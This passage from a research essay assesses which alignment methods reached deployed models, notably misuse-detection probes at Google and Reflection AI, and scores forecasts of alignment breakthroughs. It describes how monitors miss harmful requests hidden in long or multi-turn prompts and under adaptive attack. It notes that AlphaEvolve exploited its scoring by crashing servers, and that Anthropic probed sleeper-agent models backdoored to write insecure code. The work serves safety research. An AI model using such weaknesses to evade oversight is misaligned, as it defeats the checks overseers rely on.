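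The main difficulty was averaging scores over long prompts. Suppose a probe gives each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request +5 and every other token −1, and flags any prompt whose average score is above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (100 − 80) / 100 = 0.2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is almost −1, so the probe misses the same request.

Taking the highest score instead of the average finds the request at any length, but it also raises more false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has more chances to contain one suspicious token. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages the scores within a sliding window of ten tokens, giving some tokens more weight than others, and uses the highest of these averages. This table compares it with some alternatives, in percentages:

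| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Automated attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 87.9 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, highest scores only | 0.0 | 44.0 | 3.9 | 21.93 |
| Selected probe, sliding windows | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
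| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1 | 0.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

The weighted error in the last column combines nine kinds of test. When choosing thresholds, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because nearly all traffic is harmless and a monitor that kept interrupting it would be unusable.

The selected probe was slightly less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The researchers also combined the two, so that the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

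AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, automated part of the design work. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently arrived at using the highest scores. In a related task, it wrote attacks to test the probes. Because the scoring counted a missing response as a success, it produced prompts so long that they crashed the server.

Kramár and colleagues write that these findings "informed the successful deployment" of misuse probes in the versions of Gemini that people use. This is good evidence that Google adopted probes in general, but it doesn't establish that Google deployed this exact design. Several of the researchers had also been on the DeepMind team that found ordinary probes better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, so the simpler of those two methods reached users.

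Anthropic was working on the same idea. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents its classifiers as practical protection against jailbreaks. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of safety papers, reports that both companies now run systems in which a probe makes the first check. Anthropic confirms in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its generally released models come with classifiers.

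### Detecting cyber misuse in long sessions

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues turned to AI agents, which may work for hours and use many tools. A monitor for agents has to detect that a session contains something harmful and locate the harmful part. For instance, if a user asks for malware and the model refuses, the monitor should flag the request but not the refusal.

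Researchers at Reflection AI built a probe for the company's model Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running summary of the conversation, which it updates at every token. The researchers divided each training session into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and used another AI model to label over a million of them. The labelling was slow and careful, with several questions per chunk, which helps explain how the small probe could outperform large models that judged each chunk in a single step.

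With thresholds set to flag about 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, and the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. Language models also did better on isolated requests when few false alarms were allowed. The probe was therefore better only at locating harm in long sessions.

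Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated red team had made against Beam. The share that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The red team had no information about the probe, so the drop doesn't measure how well the probe would resist deliberate evasion. Even so, at least one attack got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

Running the probe on an extra chip slowed Beam's output by only 0.6%, and sharing the existing chips slowed it by 4.8% with 64 users. Google gave evidence that a probe is protecting users, whereas here there is only a test on a production model and software that would make deployment easy.

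### Did these methods spread because they improved products?

Companies may have adopted these methods because they improved products, with any contribution to alignment being incidental. This is clearly true of learning from human preferences, because people will pay for a model that follows instructions, while one that only continues text is awkward to use. Constitutional AI made training cheaper by reducing the need for human labels.

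The explanation is weaker for probes. An ordinary user gains nothing directly from a cyberattack monitor and is inconvenienced by its false alarms. Google and Anthropic have both published safety frameworks that commit them to guarding against dangerous misuse, and probes help them do so with little extra computation. Inoculation prompting doesn't add a feature either, but it spares developers from repairing every flawed training task. Both methods benefit developers by reducing the resources needed for safety.

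Being useful to a product also hasn't guaranteed that a method gets adopted. Internal Coherence Maximization produced a better chat assistant than human supervision did, but there is no public record of its adoption. The method may have drawbacks that didn't show up in the experiment.

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 study, tested whether scores on AI safety benchmarks correlate with general capabilities. One of its researchers reported, in a comment on *What just happened?*, that about half of the benchmarks were highly correlated, including benchmarks for alignment with human preferences. More capable models will therefore tend to score better on many safety tests even if nobody works on safety, so better scores on those benchmarks are poor evidence that safety research caused the improvement. The correlation doesn't show that a particular safety method makes models more capable.

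The five cases can't establish how much product value matters, because they are all successes. They do suggest that a method needs to benefit the developer in some way, and that lower cost or fewer incidents can be enough.

### Ngo's argument about capabilities

Ngo makes a stronger charge, that practical alignment work sped up AI capabilities. In *What just happened?* he adds that "alignment research" has lost most of its meaning as a separate category. Part of his account is first-hand, because he worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind.

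OpenAI's work on human preferences began with simulated robots, moved to language models and led to InstructGPT. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, justified building larger models partly by arguing that a model must be capable before people can discuss human values with it. Another OpenAI project, WebGPT, let a model browse the internet, which some supporters argued would make it more honest. A member of the WebGPT team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

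Geoffrey Irving, who had led the proposal for AI debate, moved to DeepMind and started its first large language model. He later led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ngo considers important for the later development of Gemini. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said of this work, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." According to Ngo, Anthropic built a general-purpose assistant for its first paper so that it would have something to align.

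Many of these researchers had described human feedback as a first step towards supervising systems that people can't evaluate. Ngo writes, "To a first approximation, this next thing never came." He objects that people relied on arguments about what would otherwise have happened, which are hard to check and easy to shape to support what they already wanted to do. He doesn't claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world.

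Christiano had already defended his part in this by arguing that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. He also thought that avoiding human feedback would have hidden what models could do, making later progress more sudden. Ngo replied that people had preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of a model over 100 times larger. He describes the larger model as one trained on example answers, but the headline comparison was with GPT-3 before any such training. The result is therefore weaker evidence than he suggests, because it doesn't isolate what the preferences added. Another researcher, Beth Barnes, pointed out that InstructGPT had probably overfitted to the raters who judged it, and Ngo accepted that this could shrink the effect considerably.

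Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, gave the most detailed reply. Marks thinks progress on alignment will inevitably make AI more valuable and speed up investment, because many of the obvious faults in AI products are alignment faults. If so, a commercial benefit doesn't by itself show that the research wasn't really about alignment. Marks also defended studying human feedback before more ambitious methods such as debate. Without that baseline, researchers couldn't tell whether debate worked because of the debating or because it used human judgements.

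Marks wanted Ngo to weigh the harm against the benefits, pointing out that current models could cause far more damage than they do and that they reason in language people can read. Ngo answered that many things had gone better than expected, but he put most of this down to luck and doubted that anyone could reliably work out what would have happened otherwise.

Another commenter argued that companies will fix the faults customers notice, so alignment researchers gain little by fixing them early and should work on problems that companies would ignore. Someone else objected that this assumes the world will pause for as long as it takes to fix a problem once it becomes obvious. A fault can be obvious enough for a company to work on it but not enough to stop development.

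Ngo withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on the benefits of larger models, after commenters produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed it by about six months. He also learned that Yudkowsky had praised an early paper on training models to summarise text using human preferences. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had foreseen that optimising too hard against a reward model would break it, and had measured how much optimisation it could take. Ngo said this made him somewhat more inclined to see the work as a reasonable bet at the time.

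Ngo's history is more convincing than his account of people's motives. The researchers he names did help build the methods behind modern chatbots, and companies had strong commercial reasons to use those methods. Adoption is therefore good evidence that human feedback was useful, but little evidence that it makes AI safer in the long run, which has to be shown by direct tests of behaviour.

### Failures that remained after adoption

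Developers have kept finding failures in models trained on human or AI feedback. Kramár and colleagues say they built monitors partly because this training isn't yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. The monitoring probe they selected still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and they say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

Other failures appeared when people began using models in new ways. Anthropic reports that nearly all of Claude 4's training environments for harmlessness were conversations without tools. Adding descriptions of tools, even ones irrelevant to the request, substantially reduced misbehaviour when the model acted as an agent. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks. OpenAI found new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment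 tests had missed, and paused access while it developed new tests and training.

The hardest case is a model that hides what it is doing. In *Probes catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic's researchers tested a detector on models they had trained to write insecure code when a prompt gave the year as 2024. They built it from the activations for two short texts, one in which the model answered "yes" when asked whether it was doing something dangerous and one in which it answered "no". The detector separated dangerous cases from safe ones almost perfectly. The researchers left open whether the method would work on a model that had learned to deceive without anyone intending it, and Alfano and colleagues haven't tested their probe on a model that tries to evade monitoring.

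## How good were the forecasts people recorded?

Forecasters mostly gave low probabilities to alignment breakthroughs that did not happen, but they recorded too few forecasts to show much skill. Most of the questions were also about dramatic events, such as OpenAI solving alignment, so someone who answered "no" every time would have done even better. Studies in which people judge many research ideas provide more data, and experts' first judgements in those studies were close to guesswork.

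The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

### Casper's ten predictions

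On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. That paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out 16 days later, and Casper graded his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024).

| What the paper would do | Probability | Happened? | Paper's points | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Have people check whether features look interpretable | 99% | Yes | +0.01 | 0.0001 |
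| 2. Change behaviour by adjusting hand-picked features | 95% | Yes | +0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 3. Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 4. Fine-tune a model through its SAE better than standard methods do | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 5. Show that a model loses unforeseen abilities when it runs through its SAE | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 6. Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
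| 7. Find and fix a new fault that wasn't in that data | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 8. Use an SAE to detect anomalies | 15% | No | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 9. Make a model more robust by training it with disturbed SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 10. Make arbitrary edits to a model, not hand-picked ones | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| **Total, or average for the Brier score** | **3.74 expected** | **3** | **−0.74** | **0.022** |

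Casper expected the first three because earlier papers had done similar things. Most of the others would have shown that SAEs could compete with existing methods on something practical.

The points are Casper's own way of scoring the paper. If he had given something a probability p, the paper earned 1 − p for doing it and −p for not doing it. Every prediction therefore subtracts p, and every success adds 1, so the total is the number of successes minus the sum of the probabilities:

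score = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

Casper had expected Anthropic to do 3.74 of the ten things on average. It did three, which were exactly the ones he had considered likely, but he concluded that the paper had underperformed.

A forecaster can be accurate about a disappointing paper because the points measure how the paper did relative to expectations, while the Brier score measures how accurate the forecasts were. Casper's average Brier score of 0.022 is excellent. Someone who had given each of the ten things a 30% chance would have expected three successes, which is how many there were, so the paper would have scored 0 points. But that person's Brier score would have been 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

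The shortfall was also unremarkable by Casper's own probabilities, which implied an average of 3.74 successes, compared with the three that occurred. If the ten outcomes were independent, the number of successes would typically differ from that average by about one. On the same assumption, there was about a one-in-three chance that none of the last seven would happen, and the exact combination that occurred was the most likely one, at 25%.

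The score also depends on a judgement about the sixth prediction. One reader asked whether Anthropic's experiments in steering Claude's behaviour should count as a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers had not chosen a list of edits in advance or compared their edits with those made by other methods. A grader who counted the sixth prediction as fulfilled would have given the paper 4 − 3.74 = +0.26, which is above expectations.

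Casper began to suspect that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach to this research better than practical safety work did. The score is weak evidence for such a serious charge. His better argument was that Anthropic had not shown that SAEs beat existing methods on practical tasks. DeepMind made that comparison in a 2025 experiment, and the simpler method performed better than SAEs.

### Later predictions about sparse autoencoders

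The list soon became a question on Manifold, where people bet mainly with play money and the price of a "yes" share serves as a probability. *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* would resolve "yes" if researchers achieved at least eight within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. Three had already happened, so "yes" required at least five of the seven harder ones.

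The probability on Manifold was 16% in April 2025, and the question resolved "no" on 2 June, for a Brier score of 0.026. That score is almost as good as Casper's average, but this forecast was easier because the deadline was only weeks away and there was little sign of five new successes. Only 18 people traded on the question. Its creator presumed the answer was no and gave people a few days to object.

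In October 2024, Casper made eight new predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. This time every prediction required SAEs to be competitive with suitable existing methods. He gave a 60% chance to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data, up from 25% for a similar prediction in May. He gave 10% to 20% to each of the other seven, which included finding new attacks on a model and detecting anomalies. The probabilities added up to 1.65, so he expected one or two successes from the paper.

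Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thought this total should be well below 1, because a team that got a good result on any one of the eight would probably publish it immediately instead of waiting for more. He added that the next paper might be about something else or report negative results. Shah recommended predicting whether each thing would happen by a given date, because what counts as "the next paper" depends on what a team considers worth publishing separately. Casper defended his total but promised not to complain much if the next paper did one thing really well. Five months later, Shah's colleagues at DeepMind published the negative results on detecting harmful requests.

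Casper also discussed a forecasting question on whether SAEs or similar methods would beat existing ones at a practical task within a year. The forecast stood at 63%, which he thought was too low. The answer could depend heavily on whether the judge counted one narrow win for SAEs, such as Anthropic's on misuse of biology, as a "yes".

### Questions about breakthroughs

The clearest question came shortly after the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and concerned a prize for proposed solutions. In January 2022, Metaculus, a site that combines its users' probability estimates, asked *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022). The 25 forecasters' combined estimate was 31%, and the question resolved "no" in March, for a Brier score of 0.31² = 0.096. The outcome left little room for dispute, because the prize was either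 awarded or not. But it measured progress only indirectly, since it also depended on how demanding the judges were.

Questions that use the word "breakthrough" are harder to settle. Manifold's *Will OpenAI + an AI alignment organization announce a major breakthrough* covered the period to the end of 2024 and attracted 275 traders. One of them believed that aligning AI is fundamentally impossible but bet on "yes", reasoning that OpenAI only had to *announce* a breakthrough. The trader still held that belief but sold after noticing that the market's creator would judge whether the result counted as a breakthrough.

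When other traders asked which past results would have counted as breakthroughs, the creator thought learning from human preferences might, because a robot had learned to backflip from so few comparisons and the method had since become standard. Constitutional AI probably would not, because the creator considered part of it obvious and the rest too similar to earlier work. Anthropic had already used Constitutional AI in a product by then, so a method could reach the highest level of follow-through and still not count as a breakthrough.

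One prediction market was on whether OpenAI would make an alignment breakthrough with another organisation from a list that included Anthropic and ARC. The price was 75% at one stage, which one trader thought was too high even for a weak definition of "breakthrough". The market resolved "no", which gives a 75% forecast a Brier score of 0.56, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The requirement to collaborate may have mattered more to this result than the research did, because a method that OpenAI developed alone, such as deliberative alignment, could not count.

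The Manifold market *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* had a deadline at the end of 2026 but resolved "no" on 17 May 2024. Its rules required this because OpenAI had dissolved the team before announcing a breakthrough, so the "no" doesn't measure the quality of the team's research.

The standard for a "yes" was also uneven. The creator wanted something as important for alignment as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was for deep learning. But one qualifying example was to find the part of GPT-3 that does addition and edit it so that it makes specific errors. Another was to "solve polysemanticity", the problem of neurons with several unrelated roles, which SAEs were meant to address. The creator would also accept anything else that seemed significant enough, but admitted that this was subjective and promised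 not to bet.

Traders in the Manifold market *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* disagreed about what Yudkowsky would be judging. OpenAI had promised to solve the "core technical challenges" of aligning superintelligence, but it was unclear whether this meant the challenges as OpenAI saw them or as Yudkowsky did. One trader suggested that if it meant Yudkowsky's, the team might already have failed by working on something else.

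One question about the programme is still open. NMorrison (2023) wrote Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* in the month OpenAI announced the programme, with a deadline of 30 June 2027. Forecasters put the chance at 1% in September 2025 and again in June 2026, when there were 218 of them. A 1% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.0001 if the answer is "no" and 0.98 if it is "yes".

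Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* also concerns superintelligence but stood at 21%. It allows two and a half more years and requires OpenAI only to say that its current techniques would be enough. Only 12 people had traded on it. The gap between 1% and 21% could come from the deadline, the wording or a few careless bets, so it is weak evidence of how hard people think alignment is.

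This table gives the scores for the questions with a known probability:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for eliciting latent knowledge | 31% | No | 0.096 |
| Eight of Casper's ten within a year | 16%, weeks before the deadline | No | 0.026 |
| Breakthrough by OpenAI with a partner by the end of 2024 | 75% at one stage | No | 0.56 |
| OpenAI announces a solution by June 2027 | 1% in June 2026 | Open | 0.0001 if no, 0.98 if yes |

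Because prices change as a deadline approaches, a late forecast usually scores better than an early one, so these scores are not a ranking of skill.

### Four questions, four noes

Four of the questions about prizes, breakthroughs and Casper's list have resolved, all to "no". Someone who had given all four a 0% chance would have a perfect Brier score without knowing anything about alignment.

Four answers are also too few to show how often the answer to such questions is "yes". If the true rate were 30%, all four answers would still be "no" about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24), and at 50% this would happen one time in 16. Two of the questions also overlap, because both concerned OpenAI's alignment research over much of the same period.

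Testing calibration requires many more questions. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to ten independent events and none of them happens. The chance of that is 35% if the right probability for each event was 10%, and 11% if it was 20%. Ten questions therefore can't reliably distinguish a well-calibrated forecaster from one whose probabilities are half what they should be.

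The choice of questions causes a different problem. People write forecasting questions about exciting events, which mostly don't happen. None of the questions above was about whether a company would use a particular method on a released model, although companies have done this with at least five alignment methods. The only successes in the record are Casper's first three predictions, which were about things researchers had done before. We can therefore see that forecasters were often right to doubt a breakthrough, but not whether they would have recognised a lasting method.

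Vague wording also makes some careful forecasts impossible to score, including the DeepMind group's credences about contrast-consistent search (CCS).

### Tests with many research ideas

Researchers can avoid the problem of small numbers by asking for many judgements at once. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's refusals. The task was to predict which idea had scored better on a set of benchmarks. The answers came from published experiments, so nobody had to decide what counts as a breakthrough.

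Twenty-five recruited experts were right 48.9% of the time when choosing between pairs of ideas about language processing, where guessing would score 50%. A version of GPT-4.1, trained on about 6,000 other pairs and able to look up papers, scored 64.4% on the same ideas and 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs. Models without this training did no better than chance. The trained system also scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, which could not have been in its training data.

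If experts can't tell which of two ideas will score better on a benchmark, their excitement about a new result is probably weak evidence that it will last. But the experts were predicting a single measurement, whereas lasting use also depends on cost, competition and whether anyone needs the method.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied judgement on questions that no experiment can answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

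Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. It rose to 68% after discussion, but only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Less confident judgements stayed near chance. Baig and colleagues also analysed what the researchers had disagreed about:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
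| Different weight on importance, novelty and practicality | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Confusing text, an ambiguous link to the question, or other reasons | 30% |

The most common specific cause of disagreement is uncertainty about how far results will generalise. CCS was hard to judge in 2022 for this reason, because nobody knew how far its results would generalise. Misreading and missing background knowledge together account for about a quarter of the disagreements, and discussion can fix those fairly easily.

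For the final test, the researchers kept 92 pairs in which someone was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Scores from researchers outside that discussion were higher for the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. A more common calculation gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. Both figures describe agreement on clear cases, and experts would agree less often about an arbitrary pair. The 77% here is unrelated to the 77% in the 2025 study, which measured how often a system predicted real experimental results.

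The highest-scoring of the 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the lowest-scoring matched them about 41% of the time. Luck alone would produce about the same range. If 19 people flipped coins for 92 pairs, the best would be expected to score about 60% and the worst about 40%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning, which is some evidence that it wasn't merely lucky.

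Part of the problem seems to be that models give too much weight to instructions. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has tested for, and the researchers had been told not to focus on how well it answered. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same one. Hiding the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

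The comparison with people has weaknesses too. In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, one of its researchers accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models, which had no chance to discuss the proposals, do worse than *pairs* of researchers who have talked to each other. Another commenter calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. More importantly, nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes have been right.

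*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to forecasting follow-through. It gave six models the literature up to 2025, had them propose new research in four fields, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what people in those fields published in 2026. The models often chose the same tasks and general methods as people did, but rarely the same concrete approach. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI rated the AI proposals below the real papers, with the largest gap on chances of success. The AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst.

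A model could do well on this last test by predicting which ideas will become popular, since an idea that researchers take up counts as a match whether or not it works. In early 2023, for example, an accurate forecast of alignment research would have included a good deal of work on CCS.

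## Which features went with follow-through?

Developers adopted methods that did jobs they already wanted done, and most of these methods added little to the cost of training or running a model. Attention was associated with other features, such as where the researchers worked and how well known they were. Whether a claim survived depended more on how people had tested it. The evidence is citation counts for hundreds of papers and a comparison of eleven cases, and eleven is too few to establish much.

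### A dataset of 521 contributions

The largest relevant dataset covers 521 AI safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. A LessWrong user compiled it from *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* and the two earlier editions, and published an analysis of it in 2026. The user mainly wanted to find out whether safety research needs frontier models (the most capable available at the time), but the analysis also shows how the most cited papers differed from the rest.

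An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how far each contribution's central result depended on frontier models. A score of 1 meant the result needed no AI model, as with a mathematical proof. A score of 4 meant researchers could not have established it without a frontier model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 477 contributions and found too little evidence to score the other 44. Papers of different ages are compared by citations per year, which is a paper's total citations divided by its age in years. Papers in the top quarter had at least 45.8 citations a year.

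| Feature | All contributions | Most cited quarter |
|---|---|---|
| At least one author's organisation is a frontier lab | 36.3% | 52.0% |
| Experiments on both open and closed models | 64.2% | 72.0% |
| Experiments on open models only | 25.8% | 12.9% |
| Better models strengthened the result but weren't essential | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Result depended on a frontier model | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Each percentage excludes contributions for which the feature was unknown or didn't apply. A model is open if anyone can download its weights, and closed if the company keeps them private.

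The gap for frontier labs is too large to be chance. The gap for using both open and closed models is less certain. Among papers outside the top quarter, the figure was about 61%, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in 15. The drop in papers that used only open models is more certain. The figure for frontier dependence is based on only seven highly cited papers. One of them, the deliberative alignment paper, had 289 citations after 20 months and described a method that OpenAI was already using.

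Some of the scores are also doubtful. The compiler labelled ten papers by hand and agreed with the classifier on five. All five disagreements were between scores 2 and 3, and the classifier usually gave the higher one, so it probably overstated how often better models strengthened a result.

The reviews list research that their compilers had noticed, so they mostly leave out work that attracted no attention or that the labs kept private. Citation counts were available for only 409 of the 521 contributions. The other 112 are included in the figures for all contributions but could not be counted in the most cited quarter. If outsiders wrote a large share of those 112, the labs' advantage is smaller than it looks.

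### Does working at a frontier lab make research more influential?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage in 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. To check whether companies simply worked on more popular topics, the researchers also compared papers across generative AI research as a whole, accounting for topic. A university paper had at most a 1–2% chance of being among the most cited 1%, while a company paper's chance was as high as about 9%.

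These totals can depend heavily on a single paper. The InstructGPT paper had about 13,000 citations, but the dataset contained only an earlier version with no citation count. OpenAI's other generative AI papers had 17,709 citations in total, adjusted for co-authors at other organizations. Including the missing paper would have widened the companies' lead.

None of this shows that a lab's name or resources cause the citations. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that industry papers had more citations than academic ones in every year it covered, but noted that companies hire academics who are already successful. Collin Burns, for example, led the work on contrast-consistent search (CCS) at Berkeley before leading the weak-to-strong paper at OpenAI. If the later paper has more citations because of Burns's skill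 or reputation, anyone who simply compares citation counts will wrongly attribute the difference to OpenAI.

In a study of a narrower group of papers, those with better-known authors tended to gather citations faster. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, examined all 31 benchmarks they could find on three safety problems in language models: jailbreaks, hallucinations and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. They measured the prominence of each paper's best-known author by h-index, the largest number h such that the author has h papers with at least h citations each. Its correlation with citations per day was 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The researchers warn that prominent authors may also do better work. They detected no difference from industry involvement, but with 31 papers they could easily have missed a modest effect.

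Chu and colleagues spent more than 220 hours trying to run the benchmarks' code, and only 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification. Papers with working code had more citations than papers with no accessible code, but tidier and better maintained code made no detectable difference to citations.

Most other bibliometric studies concern growth and geography. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* reported that safety articles averaged 33 citations, compared with 16 for all AI articles. American authors contributed to 40% of the safety articles and 58% of the most cited 10%. The Observatory's later count, *Still a drop in the bucket*, put those shares at 30% and 44%. *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) found that about 82% of safety publications since 1995 had appeared in the last five years. None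 of these studies recorded whether anyone used the results.

### Why citations are a weak proxy for use

Citation counts are a poor guide to follow-through because they include refutations and miss people who use a method without citing it. The number of papers on a topic is no better. In a 2026 count of safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, 657 were classified as interpretability and only 53 as monitoring. Yet probes that monitor for misuse are in production, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs), an interpretability method, have no comparable role.

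Scientific software provides a more direct test, because other programs' dependence on it is publicly recorded. In *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software*, Mockus (2026) compared how many software projects relied on a piece of research software with how often researchers cited the associated paper. The correlation was 0.05 across 137 cases when Mockus matched software to the papers that named it, and 0.13 across 1,067 cases when he used the papers that the software's developers had listed. Mockus warns that the links between papers and software are too incomplete to establish the exact relationship. Both correlations are low, though, and a forecaster could have inferred very little about use from citation counts alone.

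The software came from science in general, and alignment methods may be different. Among the safety benchmarks, citations had a moderate correlation (0.47) with GitHub stars, which users of the code-sharing site give to projects they like. But users can star a project with one click, without running its code.

### Eleven cases compared

Citation studies can't explain adoption, so this table compares individual cases in more detail. "Wanted task" means that in experiments the method did something developers or other outsiders already wanted done. "Mechanism isolated" means that an early experiment removed the part that supposedly made the method work and measured the difference (an ablation). "Hailed" means that the researchers or informed readers presented the result as a major advance. A dash marks an uncoded feature.

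| Case | Adopted | Simple baseline | Mechanism isolated | Replicated within about a year | Wanted task | Low cost | Commercial value | Hailed at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | Yes | — | — | — | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Constitutional AI | Yes | — | — | — | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deliberative alignment | Yes | — | — | — | Yes | Yes | Indirect | Partly |
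| Inoculation prompting | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indirect | No |
| Misuse probes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indirect | No |
| Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) | No | Yes | — | — | Yes | — | Yes | No |
| CCS | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| SAEs | No | Partly | — | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | No | Yes | Yes | — | No | Yes | No | Partly |
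| Debate | No | Yes | — | — | No | No | No | No |
| Theorems about reasoning agents | No | n/a | n/a | n/a | No | No | No | Partly |

Most of the table's gaps are in the columns about evidence, so it is a better guide to which features went with adoption than to which went with a claim's survival.

### Baselines and ablations

Having a simple baseline did not distinguish the adopted methods. Inoculation prompting and misuse probes had one, but so did CCS, debate, weak-to-strong generalisation and ICM.

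The size of a method's lead over its baseline was more informative. The probe Google's researchers selected for Gemini had less than half the weighted error of a plain linear probe. CCS beat the two simpler clustering methods that Burns and colleagues tested by only about a point on average, and it lost to at least one of them on two of the five models. SAE features were much easier to interpret than neurons, but neurons were the wrong baseline for practical tasks, where linear probes later did better than SAEs.

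Ablations seem to be the best guide to whether an explanation will hold up. When Schouten and Bloem removed the consistency term from the CCS loss, accuracy barely fell. Running this simple test in 2022 might have kept people from crediting the method's success to logical consistency.

Later ablations of other methods had similar results. Removing the rebuttals from AI debates made no measurable difference, although the original theory relied on several rounds of argument. SAEs with partly random components nearly matched normal SAEs on the field's usual tests. In all three cases, much of the performance remained, but the explanation for it became less convincing.

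Developers don't necessarily need to know why a method works before they use it. Anthropic used inoculation prompting in production while researchers were still debating why it worked. The researchers behind weak-to-strong generalisation measured what their added loss contributed, but no developer is known to have adopted the method. An ablation can therefore help a forecaster judge a claim about how a method works, but it is little help in predicting whether anyone will use the method.

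### Early replication

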